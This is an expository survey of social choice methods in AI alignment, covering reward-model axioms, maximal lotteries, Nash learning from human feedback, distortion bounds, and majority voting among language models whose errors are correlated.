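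Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy give a more general explanation in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. When judges disagree about a comparison, a large gap in rewards increases the loss whichever response it favours. Disagreement therefore limits the overall size of the weights, as if their total were fixed. Comparisons between very different responses, and kinds of comparison that are common in the data, have the most influence on how that total is divided among the weights.

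Hollender and Kraiczy also found that larger models don't necessarily solve the problem. Unanimity can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also fail when the reward is a neural network with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters are suitably limited. In both cases, two features and three judges are enough for it to fail. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models.

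Unanimity matters even though large groups of people rarely agree, because the judges can also be principles, as Hollender and Kraiczy point out. Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, for example, uses a written list of principles to guide the comparisons. With three principles such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will quite often be better on all of them, and a reward model that scores the other response higher is plainly wrong.

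### Repairing the rule

Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the linear reward to majority verdicts. This guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not unanimity. They proved that every rule that uses only the direction of each majority also fails to guarantee unanimity, because it can't distinguish a bare majority from a unanimous one. They constructed a case in which no linear reward respects every majority, so the rule has to overrule at least one. Whichever ranking the rule chooses, one of the majorities it overrules could have been unanimous without changing the direction of any other majority.

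Their solution adds the missing information to the Copeland rule. The method, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, works as follows:

1. Discard every ranking that no linear reward can produce and every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. At least one ranking always remains, because each judge's own ranking passes both tests.
2. Among the responses that come first in some remaining ranking, put the one with the highest Copeland score first.
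3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue down the list.

Ge and colleagues prove that the method satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency, majority consistency (a response that most judges rank first comes first) and winner monotonicity (moving the winner up in a judge's ranking never makes it lose). The method runs in polynomial time. It requires only knowing which pairs of responses all judges rank the same way and which response the majority prefers in each pair, and a developer can estimate both from a sample.

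In the six-response example, the method returns the ranking of judges 1 and 2, with c′ above c. This ranking matches judge 3's on only one of the 15 pairs, where the other judges agree with it. The method protects majorities and unanimous groups, but follows minority preferences less than the original fit did. It also violates separability, which requires that if two groups of judges each produce the same ranking, the combined group must produce it too. Ge and colleagues found that a linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the available ranking with the fewest disagreements with the judges, satisfies separability but violates unanimity. Forcing it to respect unanimity makes it violate separability.

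Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary loss and change the data instead. In each comparison, the difference between the two responses' features has a direction and a length. They prove that if the directions are spread evenly and all the lengths are equal, a linear reward satisfies unanimity for every possible pair of responses, including pairs missing from the data. The proof requires a suitable loss, such as Bradley–Terry's, and at least two judges with different weights.

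With such even data, turning the fitted weights towards a judge's own weights always lowers that judge's loss. Suppose the fitted weights rank some pair of responses the opposite way from every judge. Turning them towards the response that all judges prefer brings them closer to every judge's weights and so lowers the total loss. The original weights therefore couldn't have been the best fit.

The developer can easily make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference before computing the loss. Equal lengths are necessary in general, because unanimity can fail when lengths vary, even if the directions are evenly spread. Covering the directions evenly is harder and may require reweighting the comparisons or collecting new ones. The work is purely theoretical, so it doesn't show how evenly the data would have to cover the directions in practice.

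Pairwise majority consistency fails even with this ideal data, but Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it is desirable here. If 51% of the judges share one set of weights and 49% share another, the condition requires the model to adopt the first set outright, and to switch completely to the second if a few judges change sides. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise between the two sets.

In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues took the features and the data as given and measured how far a linear reward falls short. They added a separate correction, called slack, to each response's weighted sum. For the three responses on a line at 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 gives rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Adding slightly more than 1 to the middle response's reward ranks it first, which no linear reward can do. A linear program finds the smallest total slack that lets the rewards respect every unanimous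 preference and every majority preference. If the majority preferences form cycles, the researchers first drop enough of them to break the cycles, but never a unanimous one. The program always has a solution, whereas the Copeland-based method can fail if the judges' own rankings aren't linear.

Slack exists only for responses already in the data, so a new response's score is the weighted sum alone. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the reward model a developer would deploy. Nasipuri and colleagues address this with a second program that also penalises the weighted sum for each comparison it gets wrong or gets right by too small a margin. They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that helps groups find common ground. In each of 2,710 elections, five people had ranked four statements written by a language model. Each trial used 500 of these elections and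 described every statement with 768 features. The table gives the share of comparisons that the weighted sum, without slack, ranked in the wrong order.

| Method | Unanimous preferences violated | Other majorities violated | All violations | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% | 2,979 s |
| Smallest total slack | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% | 309 s |
| Slack plus penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% | 722 s |

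The Bradley–Terry result shows that violations of unanimity are fairly rare but not confined to contrived examples. The gap between the methods is harder to interpret, because Bradley–Terry's loss isn't designed to follow majorities. Even with free scores, it would sometimes go against them in favour of the Borda winner. The researchers also counted violations on the same comparisons they had used to fit the weights. Five hundred elections with four statements each give at most 3,000 comparisons, which 768 adjustable weights can fit quite closely, so the test doesn't show that the programs would rank new statements any better.

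In simulations with 11 judges, 50 responses and 25 features, the second program also had the fewest violations, and its advantage over Bradley–Terry grew as the judges disagreed more. With six responses and five features, neither program had any violations. In general, a linear reward can produce any ranking if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features and the features aren't specially aligned.

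### What one comparison per judge can reveal

All these rules use judges' rankings or the win rates on each pair, but some goals require more information. Suppose one response is worth 2 to every judge, while another is worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the rest. Their averages are equal, but an egalitarian developer would choose the first. RLHF datasets typically don't record who made each comparison, so the developer may in effect have only one answer from each judge.

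Even the average is hard to recover from such data. Suppose two judges mildly prefer y to z and choose y 80% of the time, while a third strongly prefers z and almost always chooses it. Under Bradley–Terry, the first two have reward gaps of about 1.4 for y, and the third could have a gap of 10 for z, so z would have the higher average. But the pooled data show only that y wins 53% of the time, as it would if all three judges slightly preferred it. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably come close to the average rewards, even with two judges, two responses and unlimited data. The welfare that a rule can lose in this way is called its distortion. This potential loss is one argument for Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the win rates directly and needs no scores.

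Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, show that stronger assumptions make the average recoverable. Each judge has a list of weights θ, as in the linear model, but all these lists now have the same length. This rules out a judge with unusually strong preferences, like the third one above. The developer can also find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction q, and can keep sampling judges from a large population. If Q(q) is the share of judges who prefer the response in direction q, the average of the judges' weights is

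$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[Q(q)\,q\big],$$

where the average runs over all directions equally and c depends only on the number of features. The formula works because the directions that one judge prefers are arranged symmetrically around that judge's own weights, so their average points the same way as the weights. One comparison per judge is then enough to find the response with the highest average value.

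Knowing how unequal the values are isn't enough. In one population, half the judges might want formal responses and half informal ones, with no views on length. In a second, half might want long responses and half short ones, with no views on formality. The developer asks each judge two questions, each comparing a pair of responses. In both pairs, one response is much more formal than the other, but it is also slightly longer in the first pair and slightly shorter in the second.

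| Share of judges who choose the more formal response | Population split over formality | Population split over length |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 50% | 50% |
| Second question | 50% | 50% |
| Both questions | 50% | 0% |

Both populations give the same answers to each question taken separately, and they would do so for any other question that doesn't leave the judges indifferent. A very formal response would delight half of the first population and annoy the other half, while the second population wouldn't care. Only the last row distinguishes the two populations, and it requires two answers from the same judge.

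Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per judge are enough to recover the entire distribution of judges' weights. A developer can then pursue any goal that depends on that distribution, such as penalising inequality or choosing a set of responses that covers different groups. One comparison per judge is also enough if judges say whether they strongly prefer a response, for almost any definition of "strongly". The result for two comparisons still holds when judges answer with random noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. However, the developer has to record which answers came from the same judge, and estimating fine details of the distribution from two answers each takes many more judges than estimating the average.

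Collecting more comparisons of single decisions doesn't help if the judges care about a pattern across decisions. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) gives an example with two goods and two recipients, in which each decision assigns one good to one recipient. A judge who wants each recipient to get one good has no reason to favour either recipient in either decision taken alone. Comparisons of single decisions therefore can't reveal this judge's priority, but a question about the whole allocation could.

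## Choosing by lottery when majorities run in a circle

A reward model gives each response one score, so when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle, its ranking has to contradict at least one of them. Suppose judges choose a over b in 60% of comparisons, b over c in 70% and c over a in 80%. A response's margin over another is the share of their comparisons it wins minus the share it loses, so a beats b by 0.2, b beats c by 0.4 and c beats a by 0.6. A Bradley–Terry model with free scores, which follows the Borda rule, gives b and c the same score and puts a last, even though b wins 70% of its comparisons with c and a wins 60% of its comparisons with b.

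Margins this large can't come from one fixed group of judges with consistent rankings. Each such judge agrees with at most two of the three majorities, so the three win rates could total at most 200%, but here they total 210%. Such margins can arise when different people judge different pairs, as in most training data, or when judges contradict themselves.

A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each response without breaking the cycle. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in the 1960s, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

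### A game between two answers

Imagine two players who each secretly pick a response. The first player receives the margin by which their response beats the other player's, or pays it if their response loses. As in rock-paper-scissors, a player who always picks the same response is easy to beat. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities p that doesn't lose on average to any response y:

$$\sum_x p_x M_{xy} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every } y,$$

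where M<sub>xy</sub> is the margin of x over y. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists, and a linear program finds it quickly. In the example, the lottery exactly ties with each of the three responses:

- Against a: 0.6p<sub>c</sub> = 0.2p<sub>b</sub>
- Against b: 0.2p<sub>a</sub> = 0.4p<sub>c</sub>
- Against c: 0.4p<sub>b</sub> = 0.6p<sub>a</sub>

So a is twice as likely as c, and b is three times as likely as c, which gives probabilities of 1/3 for a, 1/2 for b and 1/6 for c. Equal probabilities wouldn't work, because b would beat that mixture by an average of 0.07.

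When majorities form a cycle over three responses, the lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The margin between b and c is twice the margin between a and b, so a gets twice the probability of c, even though a comes last under the Borda rule.

### Which conditions the lottery meets

If there is a Condorcet winner, it gets all the probability. A response gets no probability if every judge prefers the same other response to it, so the lottery respects unanimity. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists two further properties that earlier theorists had proved. Adding an exact copy of a response splits the original's probability between the two and doesn't change the probabilities of other responses. If the same lottery is maximal for two populations, it is also maximal for the merged population,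 because averaging two sets of margins preserves the inequality above.

Near-copies are less harmless because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, they can change the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of a that does exactly as well as a against b and c, but that 50.1% of judges prefer to a. The paraphrase takes all of a's 1/3 share. In this case b and c keep their shares, whereas under the Borda rule a near-copy could change which of the other responses won.

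A response can also lose probability when it gains support. If a's margin over b doubles to 0.4, a's probability falls from 33% to 29%, while c's rises from 17% to 29%. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists this failure of monotonicity among the rule's defects. Because of it, the probabilities can't be used to rank responses by quality.

The rule is also not strategy-proof. With the three agents and draft replies from the first section, the lottery gives each draft a 1/3 chance. Agent 1 ranks them a, b, c. If it pretends to rank b first, b becomes the Condorcet winner and is certain to be chosen. Agent 1 gains from this if it values the drafts at, say, 10, 8 and 0, since b is worth 8 and the lottery it would get by ranking honestly is worth 6 on average.

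Independence holds in a limited form. Whether one lottery over a and b beats another depends only on how judges compare a with b. But the probability of choosing each option depends on which other options are available. For example, b is three times as likely to be chosen as c when a is on the list, but is certain to be chosen when a is removed.

### Training a language model by self-play

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards the maximal lottery. Rémi Munos and colleagues named the method in 2023, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces the underlying game to slightly earlier work. The developer replaces the reward model with a preference model, which predicts how often people would choose one response over another. The language model writes responses to a prompt, the preference model compares them with responses from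 the current or an earlier version of the language model, and training makes the winners more likely. If the language model mostly answers a, then c wins most of its comparisons and becomes more common, which gives b more chances to win. Training aims for the mixture against which no response has an advantage.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, proved that this mixture is the maximal lottery if judges who are indifferent choose at random. In practice, developers add a penalty of strength τ for drifting away from the original model, as they do in ordinary RLHF. The penalty makes the equilibrium unique, but it also changes the answer. For a single prompt, the equilibrium satisfies

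$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\tau},$$

where P(y ≻ π) is the chance that y beats a response from the trained model itself. Suppose there are two responses and 60% of judges prefer x. If the original model gives both equal probability and τ is 0.1, x ends up with 73% instead of 100%. If the original model gave x only 1%, x ends up with less than 3%. A Condorcet winner is therefore certain to prevail only as τ approaches zero. In that limit, according to *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), the trained model gives the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise mixes responses from a cycle whose members all beat everything outside it.

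Finding a Condorcet winner doesn't require exact win rates from the preference model. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) lets the players' payoff be any function of the win rate, and proves that the game always finds the Condorcet winner if and only if the payoff for a win is at least as high as for a tie and the payoff for a loss is strictly lower than for a tie. The probabilities within a cycle are more sensitive to the win rates. If the payoff recorded only who won each majority, the lottery in the example would be 1/3 each.

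Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared self-play with RLHF on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The model had to name a favourite colour, and each dataset had 2,048 comparisons from simulated people. One population had the same preferences as the five agents in the first section, with blue, red and green in place of a, b and c. For this population, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to red, the Borda winner, while self-play gave nearly all of it to blue, the Condorcet winner. Without green, both methods chose blue. When the rankings formed a symmetrical cycle, self-play chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on green even though the data didn't favour it.

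This experiment used one prompt and three one-word answers, so it confirms that the training can reach the target but provides little evidence about long responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also conclude from the green test that lotteries satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives, but that test had a Condorcet winner. Removing a colour from the cycle would have raised one of the remaining two from a third of the probability to all of it.

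### How much welfare each rule can lose

Since pooled comparisons can't reliably identify the response with the highest average value, both the Borda rule and the lottery can lose welfare. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure a method's distortion as the highest average utility that any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy that the method produces, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half of the achievable benefit. The basic results rest on these assumptions:

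- Each user's utility for each response lies between 0 and 1.
- Each user chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two scores is β times the difference in utility. The value of β is the same for everyone, and a higher β means more reliable choices.
- The users are independent draws from the population, and their number grows without limit.
- There is one prompt with a finite list of responses, and the policy can give them any probabilities.
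- The two responses in a comparison are independent draws from a fixed distribution that includes every response.
- Nothing keeps the policy close to the original model.

Under these assumptions, the distortion of the maximal lottery is

$$D = \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}.$$

The proof uses the fact that the lottery wins at least half of its comparisons against any policy, including the best one. Gölz and colleagues show that a policy whose average utility is less than 1/D of another's loses more than half of its comparisons against that other policy. The lottery's average utility is therefore at least 1/D of the best policy's. The proof for the Borda rule uses the same inequality twice, so it gives an upper bound of D squared. The rule's true distortion is always greater than D, and for large β it is at least about β, twice the lottery's.

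| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the lottery | Upper bound for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee less than D for every number of responses. For example, suppose β = 5 and 20% of users value a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 80% value a at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses a, but the majority chooses against it only 62% of the time, so a wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other response. However, a is worth 0.2 on average and the others only 0.08. With a long list of responses, a method that uses only these win rates will almost certainly fail to choose a. If users make several comparisons each, a method could in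 principle also use patterns in each person's answers. Even then, the limit applies to any method that gives a response no more than an equal share of the probability when it loses to all others. Both Borda and the lottery meet this condition.

The worst case gets worse as judges become more reliable, because a judge who always picks the better response gives the same answer whether that response is slightly or vastly better.

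The gap between the methods widens when the policy has to stay close to the original model. NLHF keeps its bound of D, but the bound is now measured against the best policy within the same distance of the original. When that distance is small, the guarantee is less useful because the best permitted policy may also be poor. For RLHF, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. Gölz and colleagues prove this using a response c that is very common in the comparisons but that the original model almost never writes. The fitted scores are accurate about how a and b each do against c, but can be badly wrong about how a and b compare with each other. Since the policy can't move far enough to use c, the result depends on the choice between a and b. It is not known whether RLHF does this badly when the comparisons come from the original model itself. If the pairs are drawn in a correlated way, RLHF's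 distortion has no bound at any fixed β.

A group can also do badly even when the average is good. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the bound D to every group on a list, even overlapping ones, by giving users different lotteries depending on which groups they belong to. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. The average distortion for the worst-off of six groups was 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with NLHF. It was 1.12 when the coffee was picked completely at random, so NLHF had improved the overall average while making some groups worse off. Both methods did far better than their worst case, since the comparisons in this test had no noise, which makes D infinite and leaves no theoretical guarantee.

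### Evaluating AI agents by equilibrium

Public leaderboards usually rank AI models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to users' votes. An alternative is to use a lottery over models and count every model that gets some probability as a winner. Khalaf and colleagues found that the winners can depend heavily on who votes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish speakers' preferences form a cycle. All margins are 0.6. If 49% of voters are English speakers, models 1 and 3 each get almost half the probability. At 51%, model 1 gets all of it.

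The robust lottery maximises the worst margin that could result if some of the weight moved from one group of voters to another. On votes from LMArena, a website where users compare anonymous models, the ordinary lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The most cautious robust lottery for four language groups also included DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. Compared with the ordinary lottery, it had a higher win rate in the group where it did worst and a modestly lower one in the groups where it did best. Unlike the ordinary lottery, the robust rule does not satisfy consistency between merged populations.

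*Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, September 2026) presented NashEval, which computes a separate lottery for each prompt or task. Voters see only a few agents at a time, so NashEval predicts the missing margins and adjusts those predictions to account for which comparisons were collected. It then trains a network to output the lottery directly. The researchers tested it on ten language models answering 8,742 prompts and on five driving agents in 256 settings, with votes from three judges who each had consistent preferences. Exploitability is the largest average margin by which any rival could beat the lottery, so lower is better.

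| Method | Exploitability, language models | Exploitability, driving agents |
|---|---|---|
| NashEval | 0.380 | 0.066 |
| Bradley–Terry scores for each context, with a similar correction | 0.395 | 0.099 |
| One maximal lottery for all contexts | 0.423 | 0.105 |

For the language models, scores that depended on the prompt did better than a lottery that ignored it, so adapting to the prompt mattered more than allowing for cycles. For the driving agents, most of the improvement came from replacing scores with a lottery. Ma and colleagues write that voters preferred NashEval to every competitor, but in their language-model results an uncorrected Bradley–Terry model was ahead of NashEval by 0.014.

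### Is a random answer fair?

Under a lottery, two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. In the opening example, one user in six would get c, although 70% of judges prefer b to c. Such variation may be harmless when the question is about a favourite colour, but a patient asking about a drug dose has good reason to want the same answer every time.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues reply that when preferences form a cycle, a fixed answer is no less arbitrary than a random one. Their RLHF model always answered green, but a different training run could have produced another colour, and there was one other colour that two thirds of the simulated people preferred to green. Except in exact ties, the lottery randomises only when there is no Condorcet winner. It didn't randomise at all on the pooled LMArena votes.

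Kim and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that the lottery randomises too little. If 50.1% of judges prefer x to y, x gets all the probability and y gets none, even though 49.9% prefer it. Picking a random judge's favourite would give each response a probability equal to the share of judges who rank it first, but those shares can't be calculated from win rates alone. Their method works out which shares are compatible with the win rates and guarantees each response at least some fraction of its share.

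A developer who needs a fixed answer can use the lottery as a shortlist. Ma and colleagues suggest choosing whichever winner is most useful for the task. This makes the system predictable, but it gives up the guarantee that no rival has a majority over it. If the developer always chose b in the opening example, 60% of judges would prefer a.

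## Panels of language models that vote on an answer

Reward models and lotteries combine judgments about which response people prefer, but developers also use voting to answer questions of fact. They give several language models, or several copies of one model, the same exam question or text to classify, and a program counts the answers. Most of these questions have a correct answer, so developers usually judge a voting rule by how often it selects that answer.

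Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making*, surveyed 52 multi-agent systems. In 23 of them a single agent decided (in one case a small group), usually because the developer had made it the leader, judge or critic. Another 13 used plurality or a stricter variant such as unanimous consent, one maximised a numerical payoff, and 15 made no collective decision or didn't specify a method. None used a ranked rule such as Borda. Newer toolkits offer more choice. *MALLM* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) includes ranked, approval and cumulative voting at the end of a discussion.

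### Ten copies of one model

Zhao and colleagues built a voting module called GEDI and tested it on multiple-choice exams, including MMLU, which offers four answers per question, and the harder MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten. They ran ten copies of a model with some randomness in the output and asked each copy to rank all the answers without seeing the other ballots. They applied several voting rules to the same ten ballots and counted a question as correct if the right answer came first. The ranked pairs rule accepts pairwise majorities from largest to smallest and skips any that would complete a cycle. The last column shows the results when an extra copy read the ballots and decided alone.

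| Model and exam | One random ballot | Plurality | Borda | Instant-runoff | Ranked pairs | One agent that reads the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, MMLU | 75.6% | 82.5% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5, MMLU | 60.8% | 65.9% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 65.6% | 64.7% |
| Qwen1.5 110B, MMLU | 72.8% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 72.9% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4, MMLU-Pro | 46.9% | 47.3% | 47.7% | 47.5% | 47.7% | 46.9% |
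| Llama 3 8B, MMLU-Pro | 21.3% | 22.2% | 24.5% | 22.6% | 23.4% | 23.8% |

These models are long out of date, but the pattern is still informative. Voting helped GPT-4 a great deal on one exam and hardly at all on the other, but the choice of rule made little difference on either. Noothigattu and colleagues' theorem about the self-driving car suggests why the rule mattered so little. Ten copies of a model are ten draws from one distribution over rankings, and if that distribution resembles a random utility model, then plurality, Borda and Copeland all favour the same option. The largest gap between rules in the table, 2.3 points for Llama 3 8B, is only about six questions, since just 261 of the 1,400 counted. The others were excluded because Llama often failed to produce ten valid rankings.

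Some of GPT-4's gain from voting on MMLU may have come from correcting errors caused by the ranking format. A single copy was much more accurate when it scored the answers instead of ranking them.

Three copies were enough for most rules to be more accurate than a single ballot. The GPT models did worse with two copies than with one. Under plurality, breaking ties at random would make two voters exactly as accurate as one on average, so the drop may reflect how the software broke ties.

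Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten copies with voters that ranked the answers at random, which is a milder problem than voters that misreport on purpose. Most rules held up until about four of the ten were random. Letting one agent decide alone failed first, and plurality was surprisingly robust. Random ballots do limited harm because they are spread across the answers. With four possible answers, if four voters always pick the right one and six pick at random, plurality still finds the right answer about 97% of the time, but it would always fail if those six shared the same misconception.

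### Which of Arrow's conditions the rules meet

Zhao and colleagues list which of several criteria each rule meets, including independence, but they leave out unanimity, anonymity (swapping the agents' names changes nothing) and non-dictatorship. They also label one rule "blind dictatorial", although it picks a ballot at random, so no particular agent always prevails and the rule has no dictator in Arrow's sense. Most of the single-agent systems in their survey do have a dictator if the designated agent's ranking is final.

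They say that range voting, in which agents score the options and the highest total wins, satisfies independence. This is true only if the condition is defined on scores. Arrow's condition is defined on rankings, and range voting fails it because the winner can change even when no agent's ranking does. The averaged scores in the self-driving car fail for the same reason.

| Rule | Unanimity | Independence, for rankings | Anonymity | No dictator |
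|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Random ballot | Yes | Yes, for probabilities | Yes | Yes |
| Range voting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Plurality | For the winner only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Borda | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Instant-runoff | For the winner only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Plurality voting can violate unanimity in how it ranks the options below first place. If all ten agents on a panel rank a first, b second and c third, then b and c tie with no votes, although every agent prefers b to c.

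*From Debate to Decision* (2026) averages the agents' probabilities for each answer, which treats both agents and answers symmetrically. But like range voting, this method depends on more than rankings, because an agent that is more confident in its answer has more influence.

### Correct answers and fair representation

If a panel votes to find a correct answer, these fairness conditions matter only insofar as they help it do so. Giving more weight to accurate agents violates anonymity but may get more questions right, and a 30% minority that is wrong has no claim to decide 30% of the answers. If the agents represent people with different values, anonymity is a matter of fairness, there is no answer key, and a view that two agents share is not a shared mistake. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that exams are an imperfect test of collective decisions and suggest a benchmark for how well a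 voting rule represents preferences.

The case for using panels to find correct answers goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of an odd number of voters independently picks the right one with probability p. If p is above one half, the majority becomes more accurate as the panel grows, and its accuracy approaches 100%. Three voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority with probability

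$$0.7^3 + 3\cdot 0.7^2\cdot 0.3 = 0.784,$$

and nine such voters reach 90%. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a panel of nine is right just 27% of the time.

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters err independently, but copies of one model don't. Their answers may be sampled independently, but the copies have all learned the same things. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 10% of the time on the rest, where it has learned a misconception. It is right 70% of the time overall, and a majority vote among nine copies is right only 75% of the time. A thousand copies would do no better, because the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often to each question. Voting therefore helps most when a model's answers vary a lot and its most frequent answer is usually right.

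Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. They often learn from much the same data, and *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) adds that a shared prompt and interaction between agents can also lead them towards the same wrong answer.

### How much the errors overlap

When two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that pairs drawn from 71 models did this 60% of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and up to ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even after the researchers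 accounted for company and size.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a vote. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the one that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts k judges with average correlation φ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

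$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.39} \approx 2.2$$

At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above 2.6. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time, but the panel was right 72.0% of the time, about as often as its best member (71.8%). When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

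Ambiguity in the items is unlikely to be the main cause of these errors. The answer key was the annotators' majority opinion, so some errors may be readings that many people share. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, and 2.0 on a separate test of response quality with fixed answers.

The number of effective votes is an average over all questions, but an extra vote can change the result only on questions where the other votes are nearly tied. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) argues that the average can miss a judge that helps on a small, identifiable set of these questions.

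Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often the whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that a vote can never be right when every member is wrong, so its accuracy is at most one minus the rate at which that happens. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and every pair's errors are uncorrelated. On questions with two possible answers, this is compatible with very different panels:

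| Number of models wrong on each question | All three wrong | Highest possible accuracy | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or 2 | 0% | 100% | 25% |
| Independent errors | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Always 1 or 3 | 25% | 75% | 75% |

The panel with the most problems solved by at least one member is the least accurate when it votes. Chen tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, though 17 problems are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

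A panel's majority vote can be less accurate than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Other panels beat their best member. In *EMS* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a vote of nine models averaged 87.0% across five exams, against 84.8% for the best single model. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Even when the best member would beat the vote, a developer without an answer key may not know which member that is.

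Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, and the correlation between these errors is ρ, the rate is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

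If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing each error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. One study tested 15 models, using simple classifiers called probes to read each model's verdict from its internal activations. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the correlation also fell, but the rate of shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

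Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without an answer key by asking models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Two models that accept both claims must share an error, but the check misses the error if both accept only the false claim.

### Can a better rule recover the right answer?

More complex ways of counting votes helped Kohli's panel little. Weighting the judges by their accuracy raised the result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Estimating each judge's error rates from how the judges agree lowered it to 70.7%, because judges who make the same mistakes agree with each other and so appear reliable. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proposes rules that use more information about how agents' answers relate, but it assumes that their errors are independent given the correct answer.

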